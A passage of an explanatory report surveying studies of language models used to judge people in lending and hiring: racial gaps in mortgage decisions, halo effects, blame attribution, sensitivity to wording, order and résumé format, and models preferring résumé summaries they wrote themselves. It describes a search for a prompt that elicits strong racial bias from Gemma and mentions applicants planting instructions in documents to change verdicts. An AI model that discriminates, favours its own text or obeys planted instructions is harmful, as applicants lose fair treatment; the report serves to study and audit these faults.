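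Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight offered Black applicants higher interest rates, though two showed no clear gap in approvals and one approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered only 74 per cent of requests about Black applicants, but nearly all of those about white applicants. When it did answer, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often.

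Lenders would not normally put an applicant's race in the prompt, so the researchers also tried more realistic signals of race. Distinctively Black names lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 1.3 points and raised the interest rate by 0.10 points. Naming the city in the state with the largest Black share of residents, rather than the smallest, raised the interest rate by 0.06 points and had no clear effect on approvals.

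How models compare with human lenders depends a good deal on how strongly an application signals race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that applicants' risk explained most of the racial gap in human lenders' denials. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, some of which probably reflected risks the researchers couldn't observe. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was several times larger than that with an explicit racial label, and about the same size when only a name signaled race. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), who also varied race between otherwise identical applicants, likewise found gaps larger than historical ones.

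The finding that drew most attention was that the gaps shrank when the researchers added one sentence before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision". The approval gap disappeared, and the interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the interest-rate gap.

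### What newer lending tests found

Results from later tests differ even on which group the models favour. Chupilkin stated each applicant's race, sex, age, citizenship and education, using descriptions such as "a young Black woman", and kept the finances the same. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 18 models rated Black applicants 0.94 points higher than White ones for a $10,000 loan and 1.62 points higher for an apartment. White men without degrees got the lowest average ratings in both. The differences are small and the applicants all scored well, so a lender who approved everyone above 60 would probably never notice them. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models rated minority applicants slightly higher in lending, hiring and medical triage.

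Names made almost no difference when Tripathy and Buckmann tested how Google's Gemma 3 model decides mortgage applications. They gave it 1,500 pairs of invented applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model approved 27.13 per cent of the applications with Black names and 27.27 per cent of those with White names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs.

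They then looked inside the model and could still measure a difference between the two sets of applications. When they amplified that difference and added it to approved applications with White names at certain stages of the computation, nearly all the approvals became denials. They also had a second model search for instructions that would bring out the bias without asking for it. The most effective one told Gemma to favour applicants whose presentation, "including name and regional markers", showed "social credibility". Gemma then approved 37.6 per cent of applications with White names and 10.0 per cent of those with Black names. A milder instruction, to look harder at profiles that felt atypical, produced a gap of less than two percentage points. A lender is unlikely to write the first instruction by accident, but it might well ask whether an applicant seems stable and respectable, which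 is also a judgment of character.

Agarwal and colleagues signalled race or ethnicity through neighbourhoods instead of names. They paired real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents with copies that kept the same finances but changed the area to a mostly White one of similar income in the same city region. Four small open models judged 8,373 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-area version more often in all 15 combinations of state and group, by 12.0 percentage points on average. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where it denied 54.7 per cent of the original applications and 34.0 per cent of the copies.

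Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models that Tripathy and Buckmann found even-handed on names. The two results are compatible. Their prompts included a credit score, which the neighbourhood test lacked, and a model with less information may give the neighbourhood more weight. A figure for an area's minority share is also a different signal from a name. For both reasons, passing one test is weak evidence that a model would pass the other.

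The fourth model, Mistral-7B, would have passed an audit of approvals because its denial rates were almost equal, but the reasons it gave for denials differed. Among pairs where it denied both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3 per cent of applications from Hispanic areas in New York and for 7.7 per cent of their copies. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history. A borrower who received that explanation could spend months trying to repair a credit record that nobody had checked.

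Telling the models to be fair, the remedy from 2024, no longer worked reliably. Telling Llama-3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to comply with anti-discrimination law widened its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. A lender therefore has to test the remedy on its own model with its own prompt.

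These results may not carry over to a working lender. The four models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the researchers did not use the prompt formats the developers had trained them on. No person reviewed the decisions. A real lender had refused every application in the sample, so the test covers doubtful cases better than easy ones.

### Why errors are hard to see

Unlike a rejected job applicant, who at least knows that she applied, a customer whose payment fails may never learn that a fraud score stopped it. A bank that suspects a customer of money laundering is generally not allowed to tell her. Credit is a partial exception because most jurisdictions give refused borrowers a right to know why, but a reason such as "other" gives them nothing to check.

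Outsiders can't easily test these systems. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers by sending them fictitious résumés and counting the callbacks, but a fictitious borrower has no credit file, and a new account has no history for the platform to judge.

The firm has more information, but like an employer it mainly sees the people it accepts. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 24 of them default, a rate of 3 per cent. It then switches to a stricter model that refuses 100 more people, of whom 10 would have defaulted and 90 would have repaid. Now 14 of 700 borrowers default, or 2 per cent. The new model looks like an improvement, but the lender's records don't show that 90 of the extra people it refused would have repaid. An employer's mistake may come to light if a rejected candidate does well in a similar job elsewhere, but someone who can't get a mortgage makes no repayments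 that could reveal the lender's mistake.

Research data also lack repayment outcomes for refused applicants. Bowen and colleagues could compare a model's suggested interest rates with later missed payments only for loans that lenders had approved. Agarwal and colleagues studied refused applicants, and nobody knows which of them would have repaid. Firms don't need repayment data to check whether their systems treat similar customers alike, but about two-thirds of the firms that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed were not monitoring their AI for bias or arbitrary discrimination.

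## How models turn facts about a person into traits and blame

When a model shortlists a job applicant or refuses someone a mortgage, it has turned the facts in their file into an estimate of how able or reliable they are. The employer or lender sees the decision and perhaps some reasons, but can't observe how the model reached that estimate. Researchers study this process by changing a person's description and checking how the model's ratings change, or by measuring the activity inside a model as it processes text. Almost all of this work uses invented people, and most of the models studied are more than a year old.

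### Competence, kindness and integrity

Lerman and Dover wrote five scenarios in which someone decides how far to trust another person. In one, an employee assesses a senior manager. In the others, someone decides how much to lend a friend who is starting a business, how much to donate to a friend's charity, how many days to travel with a guide, or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. Each version described the person as high or low in competence, benevolence (concern for others) and integrity, and gave a gender, an age of 20, 40 or 60, and one of three religions, for a total of 144 versions per scenario. They ran every version 12 times on five models from OpenAI and Google, for a total of 43,200 simulations, and gave a selection of the versions to 1,000 people, about 200 per scenario.

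After deciding, the models and the people rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 5. In the manager scenario, the models rated the competent managers 3.58 points higher than the incompetent ones, out of a largest possible gap of 4. People rated them 1.57 points higher. The models' average was about 1.3 for the incompetent managers and 4.9 for the competent ones, while the human averages were 2.1 and 3.7.

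The models' wide gap suits the experiment, where the descriptions are true because the researchers wrote them that way. Descriptions in real files may be less reliable. Lund's former manager wrote "a pleasure to work with", perhaps to be kind or to avoid discussing her queries. A reader who moves a rating by only a point or two may be allowing for that possibility.

The descriptions varied the three traits independently, so a manager's competence gave no information about their kindness. People's ratings of the two traits still had a correlation of 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models' correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.11. For benevolence and integrity, the human correlation was 0.72 and the models' ranged from 0.13 to 0.57. These lower correlations are the evidence that models show a weaker halo effect, but the pattern doesn't hold everywhere.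 When GPT-4o mini rated babysitters, its scores for competence and integrity had a correlation of 0.80, slightly above the human 0.78. Some of the human halo effect may also come from pooling 200 people's ratings. Some people rate everything generously and others harshly, which produces a correlation even if none of them lets one trait affect another.

Language models can show a substantial halo effect even if it is weaker than people's. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models pairs of management decisions that differed only in a detail meant to trigger a known bias, and scored the change in the answers from −1 to 1. The halo effect averaged 0.34, while random answers scored about zero.

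Age, gender and religion barely affected how much the models trusted the manager, but they greatly affected how much the models lent. With the trait ratings held constant, the models lent men about $5,000 more than women on average. They also lent more to 60-year-olds than to 20-year-olds, about $10,800 more in one model and $34,700 more in another. Four of the five models clearly lent more to Jewish than to Christian applicants. Lerman and Dover found no statistically significant effect of age, gender or religion among the human participants.

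Only about 200 people answered the loan questions, so the human result is weaker evidence than it seems. They favoured women by an estimated $4,270, nearly as much as the models favoured men on average, but with so few people this could be chance or a real preference. The age result is more convincing, because a human preference as large as most models' would probably have been visible even in a small sample.

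### Why a more regular judgment need not be a better one

The models' decisions followed the descriptions much more closely than people's did. A formula using the trait ratings and demographic details accounts for 84 per cent of the variation in the babysitting hours GPT-5 allowed, but only 21 per cent in the hours people allowed. For loans, the figures are 54 per cent for GPT-5 and 4 per cent for people.

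GPT-5's consistency does not show that it is the better judge, because consistent decisions are not necessarily valid. The scenarios include no outcomes, such as whether someone repaid a loan or lost a child in a park, so there is no correct answer to compare the decisions with. GPT-5 also consistently lent a 60-year-old about $23,000 more than an equally competent and honest 20-year-old.

The comparison also favours the model, because GPT-5 made the same decision 1,728 times while each person made it only once. People differ in their attitudes to risk and their ideas of what a business costs, and one may have pictured a food stall and another a factory. Repeated decisions by one decision-maker will look more orderly than single decisions by many people, even if that decision-maker's judgment is no better. The models also named the loan amount and rated the traits in the same conversation,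 which Lerman and Dover acknowledge could have inflated the match between the loans and the ratings.

### Recovering the weights

An experimenter can estimate from a model's answers how much weight it gives a career gap relative to a skill. Real files make this difficult because their features are correlated. Experienced freelancers, for example, tend to have better reviews and charge more, so if they get higher scores, the cause could be their experience, reviews or prices. A factorial design removes these correlations by creating every possible combination of the features. Half of the experienced freelancers then have good reviews and half have none, and the same is true of the beginners. The difference in average score between experienced freelancers and beginners can come only from experience.

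*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses the smallest such design, with two features and four profiles, to compare warmth with competence. In the game, player A sends some money to player B, the experimenter triples it, and B decides how much to return. If A sends $5 and B returns $6 of the resulting $15, the return rate is 0.40. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the results of five rounds and asked it to predict the next return rate. They used its prediction to generate five new rounds, asked again, and repeated this 30 times. By the end, the predictions no longer depended on the starting figures and reflected the model's prior expectations.

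They then described player A as high or low in warmth and in competence, and fitted the predictions to an equation:

return rate = 0.184 + (0.161 × warm) + (0.017 × competent) + (0.086 × warm and competent).

Each term in brackets counts only if its description applies. A player A who is neither warm nor competent can expect back 18.4 per cent of the tripled money. Competence alone raises that to 20.1 per cent, warmth alone to 34.5 per cent, and the two together to 44.8 per cent. Warmth alone adds about nine times as much as competence alone, and competence adds much more when the person is also warm.

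Player A sends the money, so the figures measure how well GPT-4.1 expects other people to repay a warm person. They don't show that GPT-4.1 trusts warm people more than competent ones, and a lender or employer wants to know whether a warm person will repay. In Lerman and Dover's loan scenario, where the models had to make a loan themselves, three of the five clearly lent less to people they rated as more benevolent, with competence and integrity held constant. The human participants did the same. A reference that calls Lund a pleasure to work with might therefore help her in one decision and hurt her in another.

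Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who work for the freelancer marketplace Malt, applied the method on a far larger scale in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They used values from real listings to invent 10,800 profiles of software developers in France and 16 projects. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the probability of hiring for all 172,800 pairs on a 10-point scale. They chose this model partly because the platform they studied already uses it. The table shows how much the score changes when a profile differs in one feature from a strong profile that matches the project.

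| Change to the profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No completed projects on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills instead of the exact ones | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
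| More experience than required | +0.07 |
| European woman's or Arabic man's name | About 0 |

A simple sum of these weights accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores. In this task, the model behaved much like a mechanical scoring rule, except that nobody had chosen the weights or checked whether they predict good work. Some of the weights are odd. Having no history on the platform lowered the score more than having the wrong skills, though every good freelancer starts without one. A low price also lowered the score. The model's explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience, even though the profile stated the years of experience and the freelancer might just as well have charged less because they needed the money.

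The names had almost no effect on the average score, but they slightly changed how much other features affected it. When the profile had an Arabic man's name, a lack of experience lowered the score by 0.071 points less, and having no projects on the platform lowered it by 0.068 points more. Effects like these can cancel out in an average, so Hoffmann and colleagues are right to look for them. But their conclusion that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups seems too strong. The differences are a few hundredths of a point, while inexperience lowers the score by 2.25 points, and with 172,800 pairs even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

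Recovered weights also depend on the experimental set-up. When the model ranked freelancers against each other instead of scoring them one at a time, skills and demographic details both counted for more.

### Reading an impression inside the model

Asking a model what impression it has formed of someone gives unreliable answers. For *Artificial Impressions*, Nicholas Deas and Kathleen McKeown had three small open models write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", then gave each message back to the model that wrote it. When asked "What is your impression of me?", the models gave answers that matched the original traits only 48 to 57 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. They nearly always called the user warm and competent. They did better, at 60 to 81 per cent, when asked about the writer of a text rather than the person they were addressing.

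Deas and McKeown therefore examined the numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes a text. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict "warm" or "cold" from a weighted sum of a layer's numbers. They fitted the weights on some of the messages, using the original traits as the right answers, and tested the probes on others. They trained separate probes for competence. In the best layers, the probes were right about 80 to 90 per cent of the time for warmth and 75 to 85 per cent for competence. In most layers, they also did better than a classifier that used only the words of the message.

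Deas and McKeown applied the probes to pairs of texts with matching content, one in African American Language and the other in the English typical of white Americans. The African American Language versions got much lower readings for competence and somewhat lower readings for warmth. In real chatbot conversations, higher readings for both traits correlated with answers that a larger model rated better.

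A successful probe shows that information about warmth or competence is present in the model's activity, but not that the model uses it. A probe might also detect from the same activity whether an applicant used British or American spelling, even if spelling had no effect on the score.

Another limitation is that the models wrote the training messages to order, so the probes may have learned the models' clichés about friendly or stupid people. One sample message from a "caring, unintelligent" user begins "hey i dont no alot bout computors". A probe that recognises this character may not recognise the impression that an ordinary cover letter would make. A low reading also does not mean that the writer is incompetent, and *Artificial Impressions* does not suggest that models perceive people as humans do.

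To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the model's activity and check whether its answer changes. Tripathy and Buckmann did this with names in mortgage applications. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) did it with blame in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They trained probes for five conditions that psychologists think affect blame: whether someone acted deliberately, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. Then they shifted the model's activity in the direction each probe had found, and compared the results with shifts of the same size in random directions. The probes could reliably detect only some of the conditions, but strengthening or weakening those changed the model's judgments in the direction that theories of human blame predict.

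They also compared the verdicts of 32 models with those of two psychologists. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to fire on. The general doesn't know that workers are in one of them. The platoon leader knows, and chooses that one. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none. The models agreed only partly with the psychologists, though larger models agreed more.

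### Talent, effort, difficulty and luck

Lund's reporting system was cancelled after a year, and her résumé does not give the reason. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested how models fill such gaps, and whether they fill them differently for different groups. Each prompt describes someone who succeeds or fails at something, such as a programming class, and offers two internal explanations (effort and ability) and two external ones (difficulty and luck). The researchers took the probability that the model gives to each and calculated

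d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck).

Suppose a model gives 0.35 to effort, 0.30 to ability, 0.25 to difficulty and 0.10 to luck. Then d = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The value of d can range from −1, when the model attributes everything to circumstances, to 1, when it attributes everything to the person.

If Lund's system had succeeded, a d of 0.30 would be good for her, because it would mean the model mostly credited her hard work and talent. For a cancelled system, the options are low effort, low ability, a difficult task and bad luck, so the same 0.30 means the model mostly blames her. A model that favours a group will therefore give it a high d after success and a low d after failure, and averaging the two would hide the favouritism.

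The formula also treats effort and ability as interchangeable, though an employer would distinguish between them. "She didn't try" is a criticism of Lund's character and "she wasn't up to it" is a judgment of her competence, but both raise d by the same amount.

Raj and colleagues produced about 140,000 prompts by varying names, nationalities, races and religions in 400 templates from ten areas of life, including education, work and sport. They tested three open models, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, in three settings. In the first, one person succeeds or fails alone. In the second, two people do the same task with the same result, and the researchers subtract each person's d in the pair from that person's d alone. If Lund's d after a failure is 0.30 alone and 0.45 beside a colleague, the result is −0.15, so the model blames her more when a colleague fails too. In the third,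 an observer offers an explanation, and the researchers check whether the model's own explanation shifts and whether it matters who the observer is.

In their summary of the single-person results, Raj and colleagues write that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. Some of their findings fit that summary. In some areas, such as media and economics, the models gave white people more personal credit for success than they gave East Asian people. They also tended to favour people of other religions over Buddhists and Sikhs at work.

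Other findings don't fit a pattern of bias against marginalised groups. The nationalities that the models often blamed for their own failures were Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean. The models gave mostly external explanations for both white men and Black men. They gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, which would help the women after a success and hurt them after a failure. In the paired setting, Aya and Llama gave Black, white and Hispanic people more credit for success and more blame for failure, whoever they were paired with. Only Qwen both reduced the credit and increased the blame, and it reduced credit most for East Asians. In some comparisons the models blamed white people more than others for failing, which the paper describes as the reverse of real-world power relations.

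The results for observers are also mixed. The observer's identity mattered most in the larger models by one measure, but had its strongest effects in Aya, the smallest model, by another.

The significance tests for the single-person setting also do not show whether a model treats groups differently, because each test compares d with zero for one group. Between 78 and 89 per cent of these tests were significant after correction for the large number of tests. But if a model gave every group a d of exactly 0.30, every test could be significant even though the model treated all the groups alike.

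These experiments support the narrower claim that the explanation a model chooses can depend on the person's stated identity, but which groups lose out varies with the model, the setting and the area of life. The prompts gave the models no information about the real cause and did not include "can't tell" as an option, which an honest reader of Lund's résumé would want.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the models current in late 2026. The three open models tested are much weaker, so an employer can't assume that a newer model has the same biases or that it has none. Yu and colleagues' 2026 study is more recent but addresses a different question, because it randomised names and genders to study blame in general.

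### Blaming character rather than circumstance

The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's conduct by their character and give too little weight to their circumstances. A model can make this error without treating any group worse than another. For example, if its average d after failure is 0.40 for both men and women, it blames both heavily. A second model with averages of 0.10 for women and −0.10 for men would have little overall tendency to blame people, but it would be harder on women. An audit that compares groups would catch only the second model, although the first might do more harm to someone like Lund.

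A positive d is not enough to show the fundamental attribution error, because people do sometimes fail through lack of effort. The model must also ignore evidence about the circumstances. If Lund's résumé stated that the freight company had run out of money and cancelled every new project, and the model still described her leadership as doubtful, it would be making this error.

There is only modest evidence that models generally commit the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining behavior too much by character and too little by circumstances. Malberg and colleagues tested for 30 biases, and GPT-4o scored 0.18 for this one, about half its score for the halo effect. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, Aya mostly chose external causes, while Qwen and Llama relied most on effort. Among the three Llama models, the larger ones gave more internal explanations, and the largest tended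 to blame people for failing.

More information about the situation can help. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma on social media messages, with disaster management as one intended use. The models were biased in how they weighed personal against situational causes. Adding each message's context and goal to the prompt reduced the bias and improved the models' classifications. Lund could do something similar by explaining in her résumé why the company cancelled her project.

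Models can also err by judging people too kindly. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They compared the models' answers with those of two groups of people from an earlier study. Like the people, the models generally judged the doctor's character more favorably if the doctor reported the fraud.

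The models judged the doctor's character much as people did, but they rated the doctor's motives for reporting the fraud differently, which a comparison of character judgments alone would have missed. On a six-point scale, reporting the fraud made almost no difference to people's ratings of how much the doctor wanted to help others (−0.01 points), but it raised the models' ratings by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. It also raised people's ratings of how much the doctor wanted to harm a colleague by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings of that motive changed little or inconsistently.

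*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (November 2026) found the same tendency to judge motives generously in four frontier models. It used a probe to look for the reason inside an open 12-billion-parameter model, but acknowledges that the probe may not capture everything the model represents about motive. People can also be wrong about malice, and the doctor may really have wanted to help. But organisations that screen for fraud or bad faith need to recognise bad motives behind good deeds, and a model that assumes good intentions will tend to miss them.

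## How wording, order and question format change the verdict

If an insurer used a language model to score Teresa Lund's application on Monday and again on Friday, it might get two different verdicts even though nothing about her had changed. The model may have answered differently on the second run. Her file may have looked different, perhaps because she used a new template or the insurer's software scrambled the layout. The insurer may have reworded its question, asked for a different form of answer, or switched models. It can't tell which of these happened from the two verdicts alone, so researchers change one thing at a time and keep the evidence about the applicant the same.

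### Repeated runs

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models summarise invented résumés, each under eight different names. They ran every version twice, with settings that should have made the output nearly repeatable. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. Changing the name had little effect on the factual sentences, but it occasionally changed the tone of the assessment a lot. In 72 to 88 per cent of those cases, the tone also changed a lot when the researchers kept the name and ran the model again. Most of the résumés that seemed sensitive to a name were therefore ones that the model assessed inconsistently anyway.

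That finding helps in interpreting the name test by Roy and colleagues, who put surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes on some copies of a résumé and other Indian surnames on the rest. They found no significant difference in average scores or shortlisting, but some individual pairs of scores were far apart. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from a résumé for an IT job, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. The protected-group surname got the lower score in both pairs, but it got the higher score in a pair for a legal job, 78 against 55.

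Roy and colleagues picked out these pairs after the fact, and among so many scores a few large gaps will appear by chance. But an applicant who gets 30 instead of 70 is rejected whether her surname or chance caused the low score. The average result also doesn't rule out bias in individual models. In a parallel test with names associated with racial and ethnic groups in the United States, 29 comparisons between groups showed significant differences, all in one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra.

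### Yes or no, or a score out of 100

Roy and colleagues also made the most detailed comparison of decision interfaces. They took 14 job descriptions from India, in IT, law, healthcare management, medicine and education, and had GPT-5.6 write a résumé for each that met the requirements and no more. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, in every combination, which gave 15 versions per job and 210 résumés in total. Fifteen specialists compared some of the versions and agreed with the intended order in about 80 per cent of their judgments, so a few of the edits were debatable.

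Four open-weight models (ones anyone can download) judged the résumés, with 20 runs for each. The researchers asked for the judgment in six forms: a yes or no, a category from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. The table compares yes-or-no answers with scores. It gives the percentage of the 14 jobs in which the model's average answer became less favourable after the researchers removed required qualifications.

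| Model | Yes or no, one removed | Yes or no, three removed | Score, one removed | Score, three removed | Score cutoff that best matches the yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7 | 36 | 86 | 93 | 53 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 14 | 79 | 100 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 86 | 79 | 100 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 73 |

Scores reflect more of the differences between résumés because a yes-or-no answer changes only when a candidate crosses the cutoff. MiniMax-M3 gave the backend engineer an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred qualifications added. It kept shortlisting him because all three scores are above 53, the cutoff that best matches this model's yes-or-no answers. The two models with low cutoffs are also the two whose yes-or-no answers changed least, probably because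 most of the résumés scored well above the cutoff.

The comparison is slightly biased towards scores because it counted any fall in the average, however small. A model that ignored the missing qualification would still have shown a fall in about half the jobs by chance. Better evidence for scores is that they gave clearly unequal weight to the three required qualifications in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, while the yes-or-no answers did so in only 15.

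Roy and colleagues set each model's cutoff at the score that best separated its yeses from its noes. The cutoffs range from 53 to 73 because a score of 60 has no fixed meaning. One model may give almost everyone a high score, while another may give low scores but still shortlist many candidates. If all four models gave Lund a 60, that would correspond to a yes from MiniMax-M3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra and a no from the other two. An insurer that keeps its cutoff at 70 when it changes models may therefore change its hiring standard without meaning to.

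Even the best cutoff reproduces some models' answers poorly. Roy and colleagues measured the match by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of yeses and the share of noes that the cutoff gets right. It was 98.7 per cent for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only 78.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of the mismatch may come from using one cutoff for 14 different jobs, and some may come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro weighing the evidence differently when the question changes.

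### The order of candidates and facts

When models compare candidates directly instead of applying a cutoff, the order of the candidates affects the verdict. All four models in the study by Roy and colleagues picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The increase was 58 per cent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but that doesn't quite follow, because the models could also declare a tie.

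The same thing happened when the researchers tried all 24 possible orders of four résumés. The strongest candidate was most likely to win when listed last, and less likely the nearer they were to the top. But Vohra and Ravikiran found that models favoured the candidate listed first, so an employer can't correct for the bias simply by keeping favourites out of last place.

Order matters within a single description too. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, repeated a 1946 psychology experiment in which two candidates are described with the same six adjectives, with the three good ones first for one candidate and the three bad ones first for the other. When GPT-4o had to choose which of the two to interview, it picked the candidate with the good adjectives first in 65.5 per cent of 200 pairs and the other in 31 per cent. When it rated each candidate alone from 1 to 5, it usually gave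 both the same rating. Where the ratings differed, the candidate with the bad adjectives first more often got the higher one (23 per cent of pairs, against 9.5 per cent). Hämäläinen ran these tests in January 2025 on models that are now old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but they show that an order effect measured with one question format may be reversed with another.

### The same qualifications in a different résumé

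Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested how much a résumé's look and style matter. They invented 102 candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. They wrote each candidate's résumé as bullet points, then made four more versions: one padded with redundant phrases, one in paragraphs, one in the polished style of AI writing and one with the kind of damage caused by text-extraction software. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact or gained a skill.

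The models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores afterwards. They used two measures:

validity = pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher ÷ all pairs with a known stronger candidate

flip rate = comparisons whose outcome changed with the presentation ÷ all comparisons.

Suppose Lund is a stronger candidate than Daniel Roth. When both résumés use bullet points, the model scores her 74 and him 70, which ranks them correctly. When both use paragraphs, it scores her 68 and him 71, so the ranking flips and is now wrong. If the model had instead scored Lund 70 and Roth 74 with bullet points, then favoured Lund with paragraphs, the flip would have corrected a mistake. Validity here means only that a model recovered the ranking the researchers had built in. It does not cover whether scores predict success at work.

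Llama-3.1-8B had the highest validity, at 0.781, and a flip rate of 29.6 per cent across 1,000 comparisons. The other language models had validities between 0.551 and 0.644 and flip rates between 28.5 and 45.6 per cent. In one of them, damaged layout caused the most flips and padding the fewest. All six were small open models with at most eight billion parameters, so flip rates may well be lower in the larger models that employers would be more likely to use.

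Under the paper's formula, a change from a tie to a one-point lead also counts as a flip, with the same weight as a complete reversal. Chen and Xiao report no flip rate for unchanged résumés that a model scored twice, so some of the 29.6 per cent may be ordinary variation between runs. On the other hand, they compared candidates whose résumés had the same style, while real applicants differ in style as well as ability. For example, if the insurer's software damages the layout of Lund's résumé but not Roth's, Roth gets the whole benefit.

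The tone of an answer can also change the verdict. In the experiment in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models rated answers to ten interview questions and then decided whether the candidate should advance. One set of answers was confident and the other cautious, with phrases such as "I think". The models consistently penalised the cautious candidates. An interviewer might reasonably read hedging as doubt, but some people hedge out of politeness, and the model can't tell the difference from a transcript. Instructions that some applicants plant in their documents can change a verdict too.

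### Résumés that the model wrote itself

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their résumés, and the employer may use the same model to judge them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then chose the stronger of its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

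The researchers define self-preference as the probability that the model picks its own text minus the probability that it picks the other. After they controlled for measurable features of the writing, self-preference was 67 to 82 percentage points for the five larger models. GPT-4o's was 82 points, which corresponds to choosing its own summary about 91 per cent of the time and the human one about 9 per cent.

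Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to compare some of the pairs, to check whether the models had simply written better summaries. Three models tended to choose their own summary even where the human judges preferred the human-written one, though the check was small, with 30 pairs per person. GPT-4o also preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3 to its own, which suggests that some of the effect is a preference for a style that several models share, and that "self-preference" may be too narrow a name.

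To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the judging model, all competing for four places. The versions with the model's summary were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. In a real pool, Lund would compete with other people instead of another version of her own application, and differences in experience would reduce the effect, though it could still decide close cases.

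### The wording of the question

Asking whether to accept someone and asking whether to reject them should lead to the same decision. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) tests this directly by having a model play an admissions officer and giving it the same student profile with one question or the other. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) makes a similar comparison using 18,900 yes-or-no questions about decisions affecting people. The favourable answer was "yes" in half of them and "no" in the other half.

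They measured how the wording changed the gap between groups, not how many individual decisions it changed. In some models, the wording reversed the gap. They estimated that if a man had a 50 per cent chance of a favourable decision from Gemma-3-12B, a non-binary person in the same position would have about a 55 per cent chance with the positive question and a 44 per cent chance with the negative one. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the non-binary person with both questions. The eight models in the main test were small, and a language model wrote the reversed questions, so some of those may differ from the originals in more than framing.

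Nobody seems to have tested leading questions about applicants, such as "What are the risks of hiring her?" The closest evidence is the mortgage experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann, in which a loaded instruction about "social credibility" created a large racial gap in a model that had shown almost none.

### An earlier evaluator's opinion

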